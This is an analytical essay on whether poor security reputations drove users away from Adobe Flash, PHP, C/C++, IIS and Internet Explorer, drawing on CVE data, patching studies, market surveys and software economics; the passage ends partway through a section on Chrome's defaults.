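# Do security reputations drive technology migrations? The records of Flash, PHP and C/C++, and what they imply for software in the age of AI

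## What is a security reputation, and how could it make people leave a technology?

A security reputation is what buyers, developers and administrators believe about how often a technology, such as a plug-in, programming language or operating system, leads to security failures. Critics of insecure software have long hoped that a bad reputation would push users toward something safer. The record is mixed. Adobe Flash Player, a browser plug-in that brought animation, games and video to web pages, is gone. Adobe stopped supporting it on December 31, 2020, and blocked Flash content from running in it twelve days later (Adobe, 2021). PHP, a server-side language for websites, also has a poor reputation for security, yet in August 2026 it ran 70.2% of the websites whose server-side language W3Techs could identify (*Usage statistics of server-side programming languages for websites*, 2026). C and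 C++ are still in daily use inside operating systems and browsers, more than twenty years after a trade magazine published advice to give them up.

That call, eWeek's *Its Time to Abandon Insecure Languages* (2002), followed the disclosure of two holes that attackers could exploit over the network. One was in Apache, the program that then served 56% of the sites on the internet, and the other was in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers securely. The editors wanted programmers to justify each use of C and C++, and they asked customers to "speak with their wallets". According to *Secure by Design* (2024), a Google paper, Anderson and colleagues had first reported the underlying fault in 1972, 30 years earlier. A bad reputation was evidently not enough to drive programmers away from C, and it is not obvious that one killed Flash.

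### A flaw in three lines of C

The fault in question is the memory-safety flaw, a bug that lets a program read or write memory it should not. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, includes a three-line example of the classic kind, the buffer overflow. The program sets aside room for 20 characters, asks for the user's last name, and copies whatever the user types into that space without checking its length. If someone types "Very_very_long_last_name", which has 24 characters, the first 20 fill the space. The last four, "name", and the zero byte that C adds to mark the end of a text overwrite whatever the program was keeping in the neighboring memory.

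Usually the program crashes. But an attacker who chooses the surplus characters carefully can overwrite data that controls what the program does, such as the address of the instruction it will run next, and so make the machine run the attacker's code. A related flaw, the use-after-free, occurs when a program keeps using a piece of memory after freeing it, when the memory may already hold something else.

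A memory-safe language, such as Rust, Java, Go or Swift, prevents most of these flaws by design. In Java, for example, trying to write past the end of an array produces an error instead of overwriting neighboring memory. But MITRE warns that a program in a safe language may still have an overflow where it calls code written in an unsafe one. PHP also manages memory for the programmer, so the poor security reputation of PHP websites comes mostly from other kinds of flaw.

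### CVEs, known exploited vulnerabilities and the patch gap

Much of what people believe about a technology's security traces back to a public catalog of flaws. Each entry is called a CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and has its own number. CVE-2014-0502, for example, is a flaw in Flash Player. Software suppliers, open-source projects, research groups and other approved organizations assign the numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the first chance to assign one to the organization whose scope best fits the flaw, often the product's supplier.

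The rules for assigning CVE numbers make a count of them a poor measure of how insecure something is. Only publicly disclosed flaws qualify. Software that was never publicly available should get no numbers, and a flaw in code that many products share gets only one. A technology's total therefore depends on how many flaws it has, how hard people looked for them and how willing the supplier was to publish them, so a candid supplier can easily look worse than a secretive one.

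A known exploited vulnerability, or KEV, is closer to actual harm. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of KEVs, and its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw: it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy. For a product past its end of life, when the supplier no longer issues security fixes, the remedy is to remove it. Failed attacks count as evidence, including those on decoy machines, but scanning for vulnerable systems and publishing demonstration code do not.

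The patch gap is, broadly, the time between the discovery or disclosure of a flaw and users installing the fix. Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, described an early part of this gap that is often overlooked. A chip maker may finish a fix and pass it to a phone maker that takes months to build it into an update, leaving the phone's owner vulnerable in the meantime. The later part of the gap is also long. CyberScoop reported on a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organizations, which found that in 2025 they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list that affected them, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full patch was 43 days. In June 2026, CISA issued new rules for federal agencies, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks (CISA, 2026). The new deadline is three days for flaws that meet all four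 of CISA's risk criteria, according to CyberScoop.

### The causal chain, and where it breaks

For a security reputation to reduce harm by making people leave, six things have to happen:

1. Someone finds flaws in the technology.
2. The flaws become known to people other than the finder.
3. Someone with the power to choose the technology comes to think worse of it.
4. An alternative exists that can do the same work.
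5. Someone pays the switching cost, that is, the money, time and risk of moving.
6. The old copies disappear.

Flaws can go undiscovered for a long time. The eWeek editors were struck that serious ones could lie "buried for years" in Apache and OpenSSH, whose developers were unusually careful. A flaw that nobody has yet found is a latent flaw, and a technology full of latent flaws may have an excellent reputation. Even a discovered flaw may not become public, since a criminal who finds one has every reason to keep quiet. Project Zero, by contrast, publishes details after 90 days if the supplier has not fixed the flaw. In July 2025 it also began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected.

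People who hear about a flaw may not blame the underlying technology. In announcing that trial, Willis hoped for a consensus that the mere existence of vulnerabilities is "neither surprising nor alarming". That attitude is sensible for anyone who wants suppliers to admit to flaws, but if everyone already expects flaws everywhere, one more is little help in deciding which technology to avoid. People may also blame the wrong thing. After the Apache hole, a manager might have decided that Apache was badly written, or that its programmers were careless, without ever thinking about C. The eWeek editors anticipated this and criticized the "code cowboys" who thought they could do better than the Apache team with the same tools.

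Even a correct belief about a technology's security has no effect if the person who holds it has no choice to make. Visitors to a website suffer some of the harm when attackers break into it, but they did not pick its programming language and mostly cannot tell what it is. A gatekeeper, by contrast, is a firm or body that can restrict a technology for many users at once, so where there is one, the public's opinion of the technology may hardly matter. Adobe told its users that Apple's Safari 14, released for the Mac in September 2020, no longer loaded Flash. Mac owners who relied on Safari lost Flash even if they had never formed an opinion about it.

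People outside a field can easily overrate the alternatives available to it. The 2002 editorial recommended Java and Microsoft's .NET, which was reasonable advice for a good deal of business software but not for operating systems. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes Java and Kotlin as complements to the low-level languages that cannot simply replace them; Google brought in Rust as the direct alternative to C and C++. A kernel developer who fully agreed with the editorial in 2002 had few practical alternatives. Flash developers had better options by the time Flash was retired. Adobe (2021) itself named the open web standards HTML5, WebGL and WebAssembly as viable replacements, and noted that they had matured over the years.

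eWeek's editors thought the main drawback of switching was a loss of speed, which they expected faster hardware to make up for. For new code, switching may now save work. Vander Stoep reports that at Android, changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in code review than changes in C++, and that engineers had to withdraw medium and large changes about a quarter as often when they were written in Rust. Many of the developers worked in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But these engineers work at a very rich company, and the figures cover new and actively developed code, so they are weak evidence about how much work it would take to rewrite a twenty-year-old program whose original programmers have left.

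The last link is the disappearance of old copies, and some can remain years after everyone has agreed to leave. Adobe warned that Flash Player might stay on a computer until its owner uninstalled it. In September 2024, nearly four years after support ended, CISA (2024) added four Flash flaws from 2013 and 2014 to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. A listing requires evidence that attackers used the flaw at some time, possibly a decade earlier, and does not show how many copies were left. But an instruction to remove Flash would have been pointless if CISA had been confident that no agency still ran it.

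### Four outcomes that people call migration

Writers on software security use "migration" for at least four different outcomes. The simplest is removal, which is what happened to Flash. Once a computer's copy of a product is removed, that computer is safe from every flaw in the product, including those nobody has found.

Rewriting a component replaces its code but keeps its function. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, have replaced the components that read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with new ones written in Rust. These parsers were a natural place to start because they handle data from the web, which an attacker may have written. Rewriting removes latent flaws along with the old code, but every line takes work to replace, so it suits small, dangerous components better than whole systems.

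A project can also keep its old code and use the safer language only for new code. Android is the leading example. Google (2024) reported a large and continuing fall in its memory-safety flaws, even though most of its code was still in memory-unsafe languages. This happens because developers keep finding and fixing flaws in the old code while adding far fewer new ones, so the unsafe code gets older and, on the whole, safer. The strategy relies on the assumption that the flaws left in the old code are sparse or hard to find. A sudden improvement in the tools for finding flaws would weaken that assumption.

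Reform in place is the only one of the four outcomes in which users stay with the technology, which becomes safer. Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?* carries Google's account of switching on a hardened version of the standard C++ library, which checks that a program stays within the bounds of common data structures. Google concedes that C++ will not become fully memory-safe. Automated testing is another kind of reform. Google's free service for open-source projects uses fuzzing, which feeds programs unexpected inputs until something breaks. Google (2024) credited the service with helping to find more than 8,800 vulnerabilities, since fixed, across 850 projects. Reform competes with the other three outcomes because every improvement to C++ weakens the case for leaving it.

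Usage figures can mislead badly when they don't separate these outcomes. In 2024, Android had moved far from C and C++ when measured by flaws, but not very far when measured by lines of code. In August 2026, 62.5% of PHP sites ran version 8 and 8.0% still ran version 5, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics of PHP for websites* (2026). If every version 5 site upgraded, PHP's share of the web would not change.

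### Fast enough to matter

Exposure means the flaws that attackers can still reach in copies of the software that people still run. A migration is fast enough to matter if exposure falls before attackers have done most of the harm, and if it would not have fallen anyway.

A made-up example shows why both parts are needed. Suppose that the harm from a product each year is proportional to the number of copies in use, and that 20% of the remaining copies drop out every year as people replace their computers, so the product eventually dies out even if its reputation has no effect. If the first year's harm is 1, the total over the product's life is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which comes to 5. If a bad reputation raises the yearly loss to 30% from the start, the total falls to 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which is one third less. If the reputation takes five years to have any effect, the total is about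 4.5, only 11% less than without it.

Real harm is less regular than this. Attackers may lose interest in a product as it becomes rare, or they may concentrate on the few organizations that cannot get rid of it. The second part of the test is harder to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a technology if its reputation had been better. The BBC's *Adobe Flash Player is finally laid to rest*, for example, mentions Flash's security problems and its failure on smartphones in the same sentence, and either might have been enough to make people leave. The order of events helps somewhat, as does comparison with technologies whose reputations were just as bad but whose users had no alternative. However, Flash, PHP and C/C++ are a small and biased sample. They are famous for their flaws because so many people used them for so long, and a product that its users abandoned after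 the first few bad reports would have left much less of a record.

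## Do buyers and developers choose software for its security?

People who choose software can usually find out what it costs and what it does, but they mostly have to guess how secure it is. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens in a market where sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers do not. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, a paper from 2001, used Akerlof's idea to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. (This is a different Anderson from the one who reported the buffer overflow in 1972.)

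### A market for lemons

Akerlof's example was used cars. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer the average value, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. Once buyers realize that only lemons are for sale, the price falls to $1,000.

A software supplier must also cover the cost of making the good product. Suppose two suppliers sell web servers that do the same job, worth $200 to a customer if nothing goes wrong. Break-ins will cost the customer $20 on average with the secure product and $100 with the insecure one, so the products are worth $180 and $100. The secure product costs its supplier $150 per customer, and the insecure one costs $90. A customer who could tell them apart would buy the secure one, because it leaves buyer and seller $30 to share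 instead of $10. But a customer who thinks each product is equally likely to be the secure one will pay at most $140. The secure supplier would lose $10 on every sale, so it leaves the market. Customers then realize that the remaining product is insecure and pay $100 for it, which is enough to keep the insecure supplier in business.

In principle, a security reputation solves this problem, even if it isn't very accurate. In the example, the secure supplier can break even once customers are 62.5% sure that its product is the secure one, since they will then pay $150. But it is hard to make customers that confident. Anderson and Moore point out in their 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*, that buyers have no reason to trust a supplier's claims, and that the supplier often does not know how secure its own software is. Official certificates were supposed to help. Under the Common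 Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the supplier chooses and pays the evaluator, and Anderson argued that this encouraged suppliers to look for the most lenient one. He had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and thought the scheme had not performed satisfactorily in any of them.

### Harm that falls on other people

Even if security reputations were perfectly accurate, customers might still choose an insecure product when other people suffer much of the harm. Suppose that half the losses from break-ins in the example fall on visitors to the customer's website, whose card numbers the attackers steal. The customer's own expected loss is now $10 with the secure product and $50 with the insecure one, a difference of $40. The secure product still costs $60 more to supply, so a fully informed customer will choose the insecure one, although spending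 the extra $60 would prevent $80 of expected harm.

Anderson, borrowing an example from the economist Hal Varian, writes that a person might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from taking it over and using it to flood Amazon's website with traffic. Cash machines provide some real evidence. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet. According to Anderson and Moore, British banks spent more on security than American ones and still suffered more fraud, because staff who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously became careless. The comparison covers only a few countries, which differed in other ways too, but it fits the theory well.

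### Why being early beats being secure

Software also has network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Developers write programs for the platform with the most users, and those programs attract still more users. Anderson concluded that a supplier who wants to dominate such a market acts rationally by shipping early and fixing problems by version 3. Strong security can even be a disadvantage at this stage, because it makes work harder for the outside developers whose programs the platform needs.

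By the time a platform has a bad reputation, its customers have trained their staff on it and bought other software that depends on it. If moving away would cost a firm $50,000 and prevent $8,000 a year in losses from the insecure product, the move would take more than six years to pay for itself. Anderson observed that managers often buy from well-known suppliers even when they know the product is inferior, because they are unlikely to be fired for it when things go wrong.

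Some secure technologies have nevertheless spread widely. Anderson and Moore contrast SSH, a secure login protocol, with a more secure version of the internet's domain name system, which had struggled to gain users. SSH benefited each firm that installed it, whatever other firms did, while the secure name system needed most organizations to adopt it together. Programming languages fall between these two cases. A firm can adopt a safer language on its own, but it then has to do without much of the code others have written for the old one.

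### How developers pick a language

This shared code seems to matter more to programmers than safety does. For *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption*, Meyerovich and Rabkin (2013) surveyed 1,679 people in 2012, 92% of them professional programmers. They asked each person to think of the last project they had worked on and to rate how much each of 14 factors had mattered in choosing its language. The four possible answers ran from "none" to "strong". Asking about a real project was sensible because programmers might claim higher principles if asked about languages in general.

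The availability of open-source libraries (free, ready-made code) came first, and more than 60% of respondents said it had a medium or strong influence. The next four factors were existing code that the project was extending, the group's previous use of the language, the programmer's own familiarity with it and the team's familiarity. Safety and correctness, which the survey treated as a single factor, came tenth, behind performance, portability, speed of development and tools. The survey did not list security separately. Someone who cared a great deal about attackers would probably have marked "safety/correctness", but so would someone who only wanted fewer crashes, so security may have had even less influence than tenth place suggests.

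Meyerovich and Rabkin also examined more than 200,000 projects on SourceForge, then the main host for open-source software. A model that used only a language's popularity and the developer's previous language predicted over 75% of developers' language choices. This result agrees with the survey and doesn't depend on people's accounts of their own motives.

These results have two limitations as evidence about developers today. Most of the survey's respondents arrived through links on technology news sites such as Slashdot, so they were not a random sample. The survey also came three years before Rust's first stable release, when C and C++ programmers still had few safe alternatives. Respondents at companies with more than 100 employees gave more weight to correctness than those at smaller companies, but also more to existing code, which keeps a company using the language it already has.

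### Organizations that did not install free fixes

Installing a fix is usually much easier than switching products, so if organizations reacted strongly to news of security flaws, they should at least update. *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) tracked the server software of more than 150,000 medium and large US organizations from 2000 to 2018 and found that 57% were using software with severe known flaws even when secure versions were available.

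Organizations' responses depended partly on how hard it was to update, including whether their software ran on a cloud platform and whether the new version was a small change or a major overhaul. But much of the variation was hard to explain by the organizations' observable characteristics, and the economists suggest that security policy should take account of how attentive different organizations are. This counts against the idea that reputations drive migration, because an administrator who has not noticed a severe flaw in the version they are running is unlikely to have a considered opinion of the product's security record.

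### Gartner's advice to leave IIS

The most direct test of a bad reputation came in September 2001, after two worms, Code Red and Nimda, had spread through flaws in IIS, Microsoft's web server. The research firm Gartner recommended that companies hit by both should "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS". The Register (2001) thought this remarkable from a firm known for its diplomatic language. The alternatives included Apache, which was free and already more popular than IIS.

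Netcraft, a British company, surveyed the web's servers every month. It counted all sites, and also "active" sites, which left out most of the domain names that people had registered but were not using. Microsoft's share moved in opposite directions on the two measures:

| Survey (2001) | Share of all sites | Share of active sites |
|---|---|---|
| September | 27.46% | 30.00% |
| October | 28.99% | 28.49% |
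| November | 29.74% | 26.40% |
| December | 30.75% | 26.62% |

Most of the fall in active sites had nothing to do with security. The *October 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey* (Prettejohn, 2001) attributed October's loss mainly to Homestead, a company that hosted free websites on IIS and had cut off many of its users until they paid. Netcraft (2001) gave the same explanation for November.

Prettejohn counted 131,417 sites that had moved from IIS to other web servers, including the National Basketball Association's. That is about 1.5% of the 8.9 million IIS sites in the September survey, and the count does not subtract sites that moved to IIS. The British royal family's site, for example, switched from Linux to IIS at the end of October because its new designers preferred IIS. Most of the sites that left IIS chose Apache, although it was the only rival with no campaign to attract them. Two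 commercial rivals, Zeus and Netscape-Enterprise, gained about 3,200 sites between them.

Many more administrators kept IIS and patched it. Among the IIS sites Netcraft tested that handled encrypted transactions, such as online shops, 35% were vulnerable to Code Red in July and only 2% in August. Microsoft had released a single patch that fixed several old flaws along with the one the worm used, and Netcraft thought Code Red had been too disruptive for administrators to ignore. The reputation of IIS therefore led administrators to fix their servers rather than switch to other software. But in October, 11% of the tested sites still had a back door through which an attacker could run commands.

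Other administrators switched their servers off. According to a report in Information Security News, of the 80,000 internet addresses where IIS had disappeared after the worms, only about 2,000 were found running a competing server. Switching a server off protected the people it might have attacked at least as well as moving it to Apache would have.

Gartner's advice can explain little of the fall in IIS's share during 2002, even allowing for the months that large companies take to plan such changes. OODA Loop's *There's life left in IIS* reports that IIS peaked at 35% of sites in March 2002 and was below 28% by the end of the year, "perhaps as a result" of Gartner's recommendation. But six percentage points of that fall came in August alone, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Netcraft* (2002) traced them to two companies. Homestead had deleted a million sites because its advertising business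 was failing, and the domain registrar Register.com had put Linux in front of its Windows machines.

Six years after the advice, Netcraft's *October 2007 Web Server Survey* (2007) put Microsoft at 38.23% of active sites, well above its share when the worms struck. Customers may still have cared about security. Bill Gates had told Microsoft's employees in 2002 to concentrate on making its software more secure, and some customers may have returned because they believed this had worked. IIS did eventually decline, but so much later that the two worms of 2001 are unlikely to explain it. By July 2026 Microsoft's software ran on only 5.73% of the computers that serve the web, according to Netcraft's *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026), though this measure differs from active sites.

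### Downloads of Firefox

Browsers should be among the easiest products for users to abandon over a bad security reputation. In 2004, a person could install a free rival to Microsoft's Internet Explorer in minutes and keep Internet Explorer for sites that needed it. That June, attackers broke into several well-known websites and used them to infect visitors through Internet Explorer. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, noted in its advisory that people could reduce their exposure by using a different browser.

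Broersma (2004), in *IE Flaws Boost Browser Switching*, reported that downloads of Firefox, then a preview release from the Mozilla Foundation, doubled to more than 200,000 on the day the advice appeared. Over the following days, Mozilla's daily downloads were three to five times their earlier rate. Interest continued into the autumn. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, cite nearly 8 million Firefox downloads between September and November.

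These numbers are large, and their timing makes it very likely that the security news caused the first jump. But downloads are a poor guide to lasting share. Someone who tries Firefox for an afternoon and goes back to Internet Explorer counts the same as someone who stays for ten years, and someone who installs it on three computers may count three times. Firefox's user base was also doubling every few months before the attacks, so some of the later downloads would have happened anyway. And it started from a small base. In July 2004, Internet Explorer had about 95% of the market, while Mozilla and Netscape together had 3.5%.

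Businesses had more trouble leaving Internet Explorer than individuals did. Many ran internal applications that worked only in that browser, and Broersma reported that this made them reluctant to drop it. US-CERT also warned that even after a switch, other Windows programs might still use parts of Internet Explorer in the background.

Internet Explorer eventually lost its dominance, mostly to Google's Chrome, which did not exist in 2004. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) puts Chrome's market share at 53.2% in 2017. Google had promoted Chrome for its speed, simplicity and security, and we cannot tell from market share alone which of the three persuaded people.

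### Do suppliers feel the pressure?

A bad reputation could reduce harm without many users leaving, if the fear of losing them makes suppliers more careful. Share prices are one possible sign of that fear. Telang and Wattal collected 146 announcements of security flaws in the products of 18 publicly traded companies, from January 1999 to May 2004. For each announcement, they used the previous months' prices to estimate how the company's shares normally moved with the NASDAQ index, then compared that day's price change with the change they expected. They excluded days when the company had other major news, such as a merger.

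On average the shares fell 0.63% more than expected, a loss of about $0.86 billion in market value per announcement. The fall was 0.8 percentage points larger when the company had no patch ready. It is unclear whether the loss lasted. The average loss was 0.25% over the announcement day and the next five trading days, and 0.8% over ten days, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Ordinary price movements over two weeks are large enough to hide an effect of this size. Microsoft accounts for more than 40% of the sample. Investors may also have been reacting to the cost of writing and distributing a patch, rather than expecting customers to leave. The larger fall for unpatched flaws fits either explanation.

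Jo looked at how quickly browser makers fixed their flaws. Browsers are free, so Jo assumes that they compete on quality, and in the model quality means security. Some users stay with their browser whatever happens, and the rest divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to how secure each one is. Each maker then chooses a level of security, *s*, equal to

*s* = √[(1 − *B*) × (*n* − 1)/*n*² × *a*/*φ*]

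where *n* is the number of browsers, *B* is the share of users who never switch, *a* is the revenue from each user and *φ* reflects how expensive security is. A monopolist chooses zero, because its users have nowhere to go. With two or more browsers, extra rivals reduce security, since each maker is competing for a smaller slice of the market: going from two browsers to four lowers *s* by about 13%. Loyal users reduce it as well. If their share rises from half to three quarters, *s* falls by about 29%. The second result is the important one for security reputations, because it means that lock-in weakens the incentive to fix flaws even when the remaining users are well informed and ready to leave.

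Jo tested the model on 586 browser flaws patched between 2007 and 2016. Makers took an average of 100 days to patch them. They were about five days faster when they had one fewer rival, as the model predicts. A maker with more than 40% of the market was slower than others, but this was statistically clear with only one of Jo's two methods. Both findings are fragile. Three quarters of the flaws were in Internet Explorer, and the number of significant browsers varied only between four and eight, so it is hard to separate the effect of competition from other changes over the decade.

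Publicity appeared to affect patching speed far more than the number of rivals did. Makers patched flaws about 50 days sooner when the details became public on schedule or earlier. However, the research programs that supplied the data often published the details once a patch was out, so in some of these cases the quick patch must have caused the early disclosure.

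## What ended Flash, and how long did it take?

Most administrators who worried about IIS patched it and kept using it. But Flash Player lost nearly all of its users, so it looks like the best case for the view that a bad security reputation can end a technology's use.

Flash appeared in 1996, when web pages could show little more than text and pictures. A designer who wanted a game or a video on a page made it as a Flash file, and the visitor's browser passed the file to the Flash Player plug-in, which ran it. MIT Technology Review's *Steve Jobs Unleashes Harsh Criticism of Flash* (2010) described the plug-in as near-ubiquitous on desktop computers. Jobs (2010), in *Thoughts on Flash*, quoted Adobe's claim that 75% of the video on the web was in Flash. Jobs, then the head of Apple, was explaining in an open letter why iPhones and iPads would not run it. These were the main events from then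 on:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2010 | Jobs publishes the letter |
| 2010 | Apple stops installing Flash on new Macs |
| 2011 | Adobe gives up Flash for mobile devices |
| 2015 | YouTube officially moves its videos to HTML5 |
| July 2015 | A leak from the company Hacking Team reveals unpatched Flash flaws, and Firefox blocks the plug-in |
| September 2015 | Chrome pauses small Flash items until the user clicks on them |
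| January to October 2017 | Chrome starts asking permission to run Flash, on more and more sites |
| July 2017 | Adobe announces that support will end |
| July 2019 | Chrome turns Flash off by default |
| December 31, 2020 | Adobe's support ends |
| January 12, 2021 | Adobe blocks Flash content from running |

### From 80% of Chrome users to 8%

The best measure of how many people still came across Flash comes from Google's Chrome browser. Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome*, posted on the day of Adobe's announcement in July 2017, reported that the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a site with Flash each day had fallen from 80% to 17% in three years. In early 2018 Parisa Tabriz, a director of engineering at Google, put the share at 8% in a conference talk, according to Shaikh's *End of Flash Is Close*.

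The share fell by about 40% a year from 2014 to 2017. At that rate it would have been about 13% in early 2018, but the actual share was lower, so the last part of the fall was faster. By that time Chrome was asking users for permission the first time they encountered Flash on any site, which may explain much of the difference. With only three figures, we cannot tell whether the fall had already sped up before then.

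Many of these users never knew they were running Flash. In August 2016, Google wrote that more than 90% of the Flash on the web loaded behind the scenes for purposes such as page analytics (quoted in Business Insider's *Google just put the nail in Adobe Flash's coffin*). Part of the fall must therefore have come from advertisers and analytics firms replacing these hidden files, rather than from people giving up games and videos.

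Flash was on far fewer websites than Chrome's figures might suggest. W3Techs estimated that more than 11% of sites used it in 2015 and 8.6% a year later, as cited by Reisinger (2016) in *How Security Flaws, HTML5 Sent Adobe Flash Into Decline*. By early 2018 the figure was 5%, according to Schoenfield in *Despite Decline in Use of Adobe Flash, Vulnerabilities Will Continue to Cause Concern*, an analysis from the security company McAfee. These few sites could reach so many people because some were enormous. YouTube, Facebook and Amazon were among the ten domains with the most Flash use in Chrome, according to LaForge (2016) in *Intent to implement*.

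### Attacks on Flash

The number of recorded vulnerabilities in Flash rose sharply while people were leaving it. Comparitech counts one Flash CVE in 2005, 76 in 2014, and 595 in 2015 and 2016 combined. Sources disagree about how sudden the jump was. Solutionary (2016), a security firm, put the increase in 2015 at almost 312%, while Wccftech's *Flash Player Survived 2015 with Over 300 Bug Fixes* reports that the monthly number of fixes only doubled.

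Some of the increase came from people looking harder for bugs. In *The Year In Flash*, a 2016 talk, Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero said that she had reported a third of Flash's vulnerabilities, so a good deal of Flash's bad record came from one researcher at a rival company. By then she was finding about one bug a week, down from one a day.

Criminals' use of Flash is better evidence of harm. Many criminals used exploit kits, which are packages of ready-made attacks. A kit's customer supplies malware and brings victims to a web page, often through a hacked site or a malicious advertisement. Code on the page checks the visitor's browser and plug-ins and launches the attack most likely to work. Recorded Future's *Gone in a Flash* describes one group of servers behind a kit called Angler that reportedly targeted up to 90,000 people a day and brought in more than $30 million a year.

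Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, also ranked the flaws that exploit kits used. Flash's share of the top ten fell along with the number of new severe flaws, which are those scoring at least 9 out of 10 on the standard scale. Schoenfield gives the counts of severe flaws:

| Year | New severe Flash flaws | Flash flaws in the exploit-kit top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 294 | 8 |
| 2016 | 224 | 6 |
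| 2017 | 60 | 3 |

The ranking depends on how often web sources, including criminal forums, linked a flaw to a kit, so it measures discussion of attacks rather than how often they happened. Flash flaws filled all ten places on Solutionary's list for 2015.

Recorded Future's *Is Flash’s Exploit Crown Slipping?* (2018) attributes the drop mainly to fewer people using Flash. It probably also helped that Adobe had been making the player harder to exploit since late 2014 and that organizations were patching it faster. *Adobe Fixes Half a Dozen Flash Vulnerabilities and More* (Sarwate, 2017) reports that the time to patch 80% of Flash flaws fell from 144 days in 2015 to 62 days in 2016. Even 62 days left attackers plenty of time, since exploit kits sometimes began using a new Flash flaw as soon as it became public.

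### Reputation, phones or HTML5?

If Flash's security reputation ended it, its use should have fallen soon after it became notorious, and fallen faster after especially bad news. Flash was notorious by 2010, when Jobs's letter mentioned that the security company Symantec had singled it out for having one of the worst security records of 2009. In 2014, 80% of desktop Chrome users still encountered it every day.

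The news was especially bad in July 2015, when someone published files stolen from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. According to Silvanovich, the files contained two Flash flaws that Adobe had not patched. Criminals immediately added both to exploit kits. A photograph in *Adobe Plans to Kill the Flash Media Player* (Vanian, 2017) shows Firefox blocking the plug-in on July 14 because of a security issue.

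W3Techs' figures show no clear effect from the leak. The share of sites using Flash had been declining steadily since 2011, according to Schoenfield. It fell by roughly a quarter in the year that included the leak, and at about the same yearly rate over the next two years. Site owners may have been slow to react, or the decline might have slowed without the leak. But nothing in the dates suggests that owners rushed to drop Flash because of it.

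Flash's exclusion from phones fits the dates better. The iPhone never ran Flash, so a site needed a version without it to reach iPhone visitors, and desktop visitors could then use that version too. If this explanation is right, the decline should have begun as phones became popular, and Flash should have lasted longest in things people do at a desk. The decline on websites did begin around 2011. Forrester analyst Jeffrey Hammond, quoted in eWeek's *Adobe Phasing Out Flash Player, Will End Support in 2020*, blamed the shift to "mobile-first" development and particularly Apple's refusal to support Flash. Flash lasted longest in desktop games, and as late as 2018, Recorded Future found that 24 of the top 25 games on Facebook still ran on it.

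Security apparently played only a small part in Apple's refusal. Jobs gave six reasons. The first five were that Flash belonged entirely to Adobe; that most web video was available without it; that it was unreliable and insecure, and ran badly on phones; that it drained the battery; and that its menus often assumed a mouse pointer, which a touchscreen doesn't have. He said an iPhone could play video for up to 10 hours when a chip decoded it, but for less than 5 when software did, as most Flash sites then required. The sixth reason, which he called the most important, was that developers who built iPhone apps with Adobe's tools could use Apple's new features only once Adobe chose to support them. Apple would have had this commercial worry even if Flash had been perfectly secure. Elmer-DeWitt (2010), in *Why Is Steve Jobs Flash-obsessed?*, doubted that Jobs's technical complaints, which included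 security holes, were the whole motive.

Flash faced other obstacles on phones besides Apple's refusal. Jobs said that Adobe had promised Flash for smartphones in early 2009 and then postponed it three times. According to Ducklin's *Adobe Flash*, Apple later relented on its ban on apps made with Flash, but Adobe showed little interest and gave up on mobile Flash in 2011. So Flash might have failed on phones even with a better reputation and Apple's cooperation, because it ran badly there.

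The remaining candidate is HTML5, the version of the web's own page language that can play video and animation without a plug-in. If Flash's users were waiting for a mature replacement, each use of Flash should have ended soon after browsers could do the same job. The order of Chrome's restrictions, set out in Chromium's *Flash Roadmap*, matches this closely. Advertisers used Flash items five pixels square or smaller to detect whether an ad was visible. Chrome 51 introduced a built-in way to do this, and Chrome 53 blocked the Flash items. Chrome exempted items from the site itself, which small sites used for jobs like copying text to the clipboard, and removed the exemption in August 2017, once browsers handled those jobs well.

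Games came last because they needed the most from a replacement. In 2016 a developer asked Google to wait for WebAssembly, a technology that lets browsers run demanding programs quickly. Adobe's *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* (2017) later listed WebAssembly among the replacements for Flash.

Neither Adobe's announcement nor LaForge's proposal for Chrome gave insecurity as a reason for ending Flash. The proposal said that HTML5 loaded faster and used less power. These omissions are weak evidence that security didn't matter, because Adobe had little reason to publicize its product's flaws and Google was working closely with Adobe. Google's 2017 notice did mention that open web technologies were more secure.

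The effects of phones and HTML5 are hard to separate, since Apple's refusal to support Flash gave developers a reason to use HTML5, and HTML5 made the refusal bearable for Apple's customers. Together they explain when most of the decline happened. Comparitech thought Flash thoroughly insecure, but concluded that HTML5 would have ended Flash even without its security problems. The security reputation probably mattered more at the end. An old plug-in with few users might otherwise have lingered for years, but constant attacks by criminals made Flash worth some trouble to remove.

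### How browser makers changed the default

In 2016 about half of desktop users had Chrome, so Google could change what most websites found worth offering without persuading any visitors. It did this mainly through Chrome's default settings.

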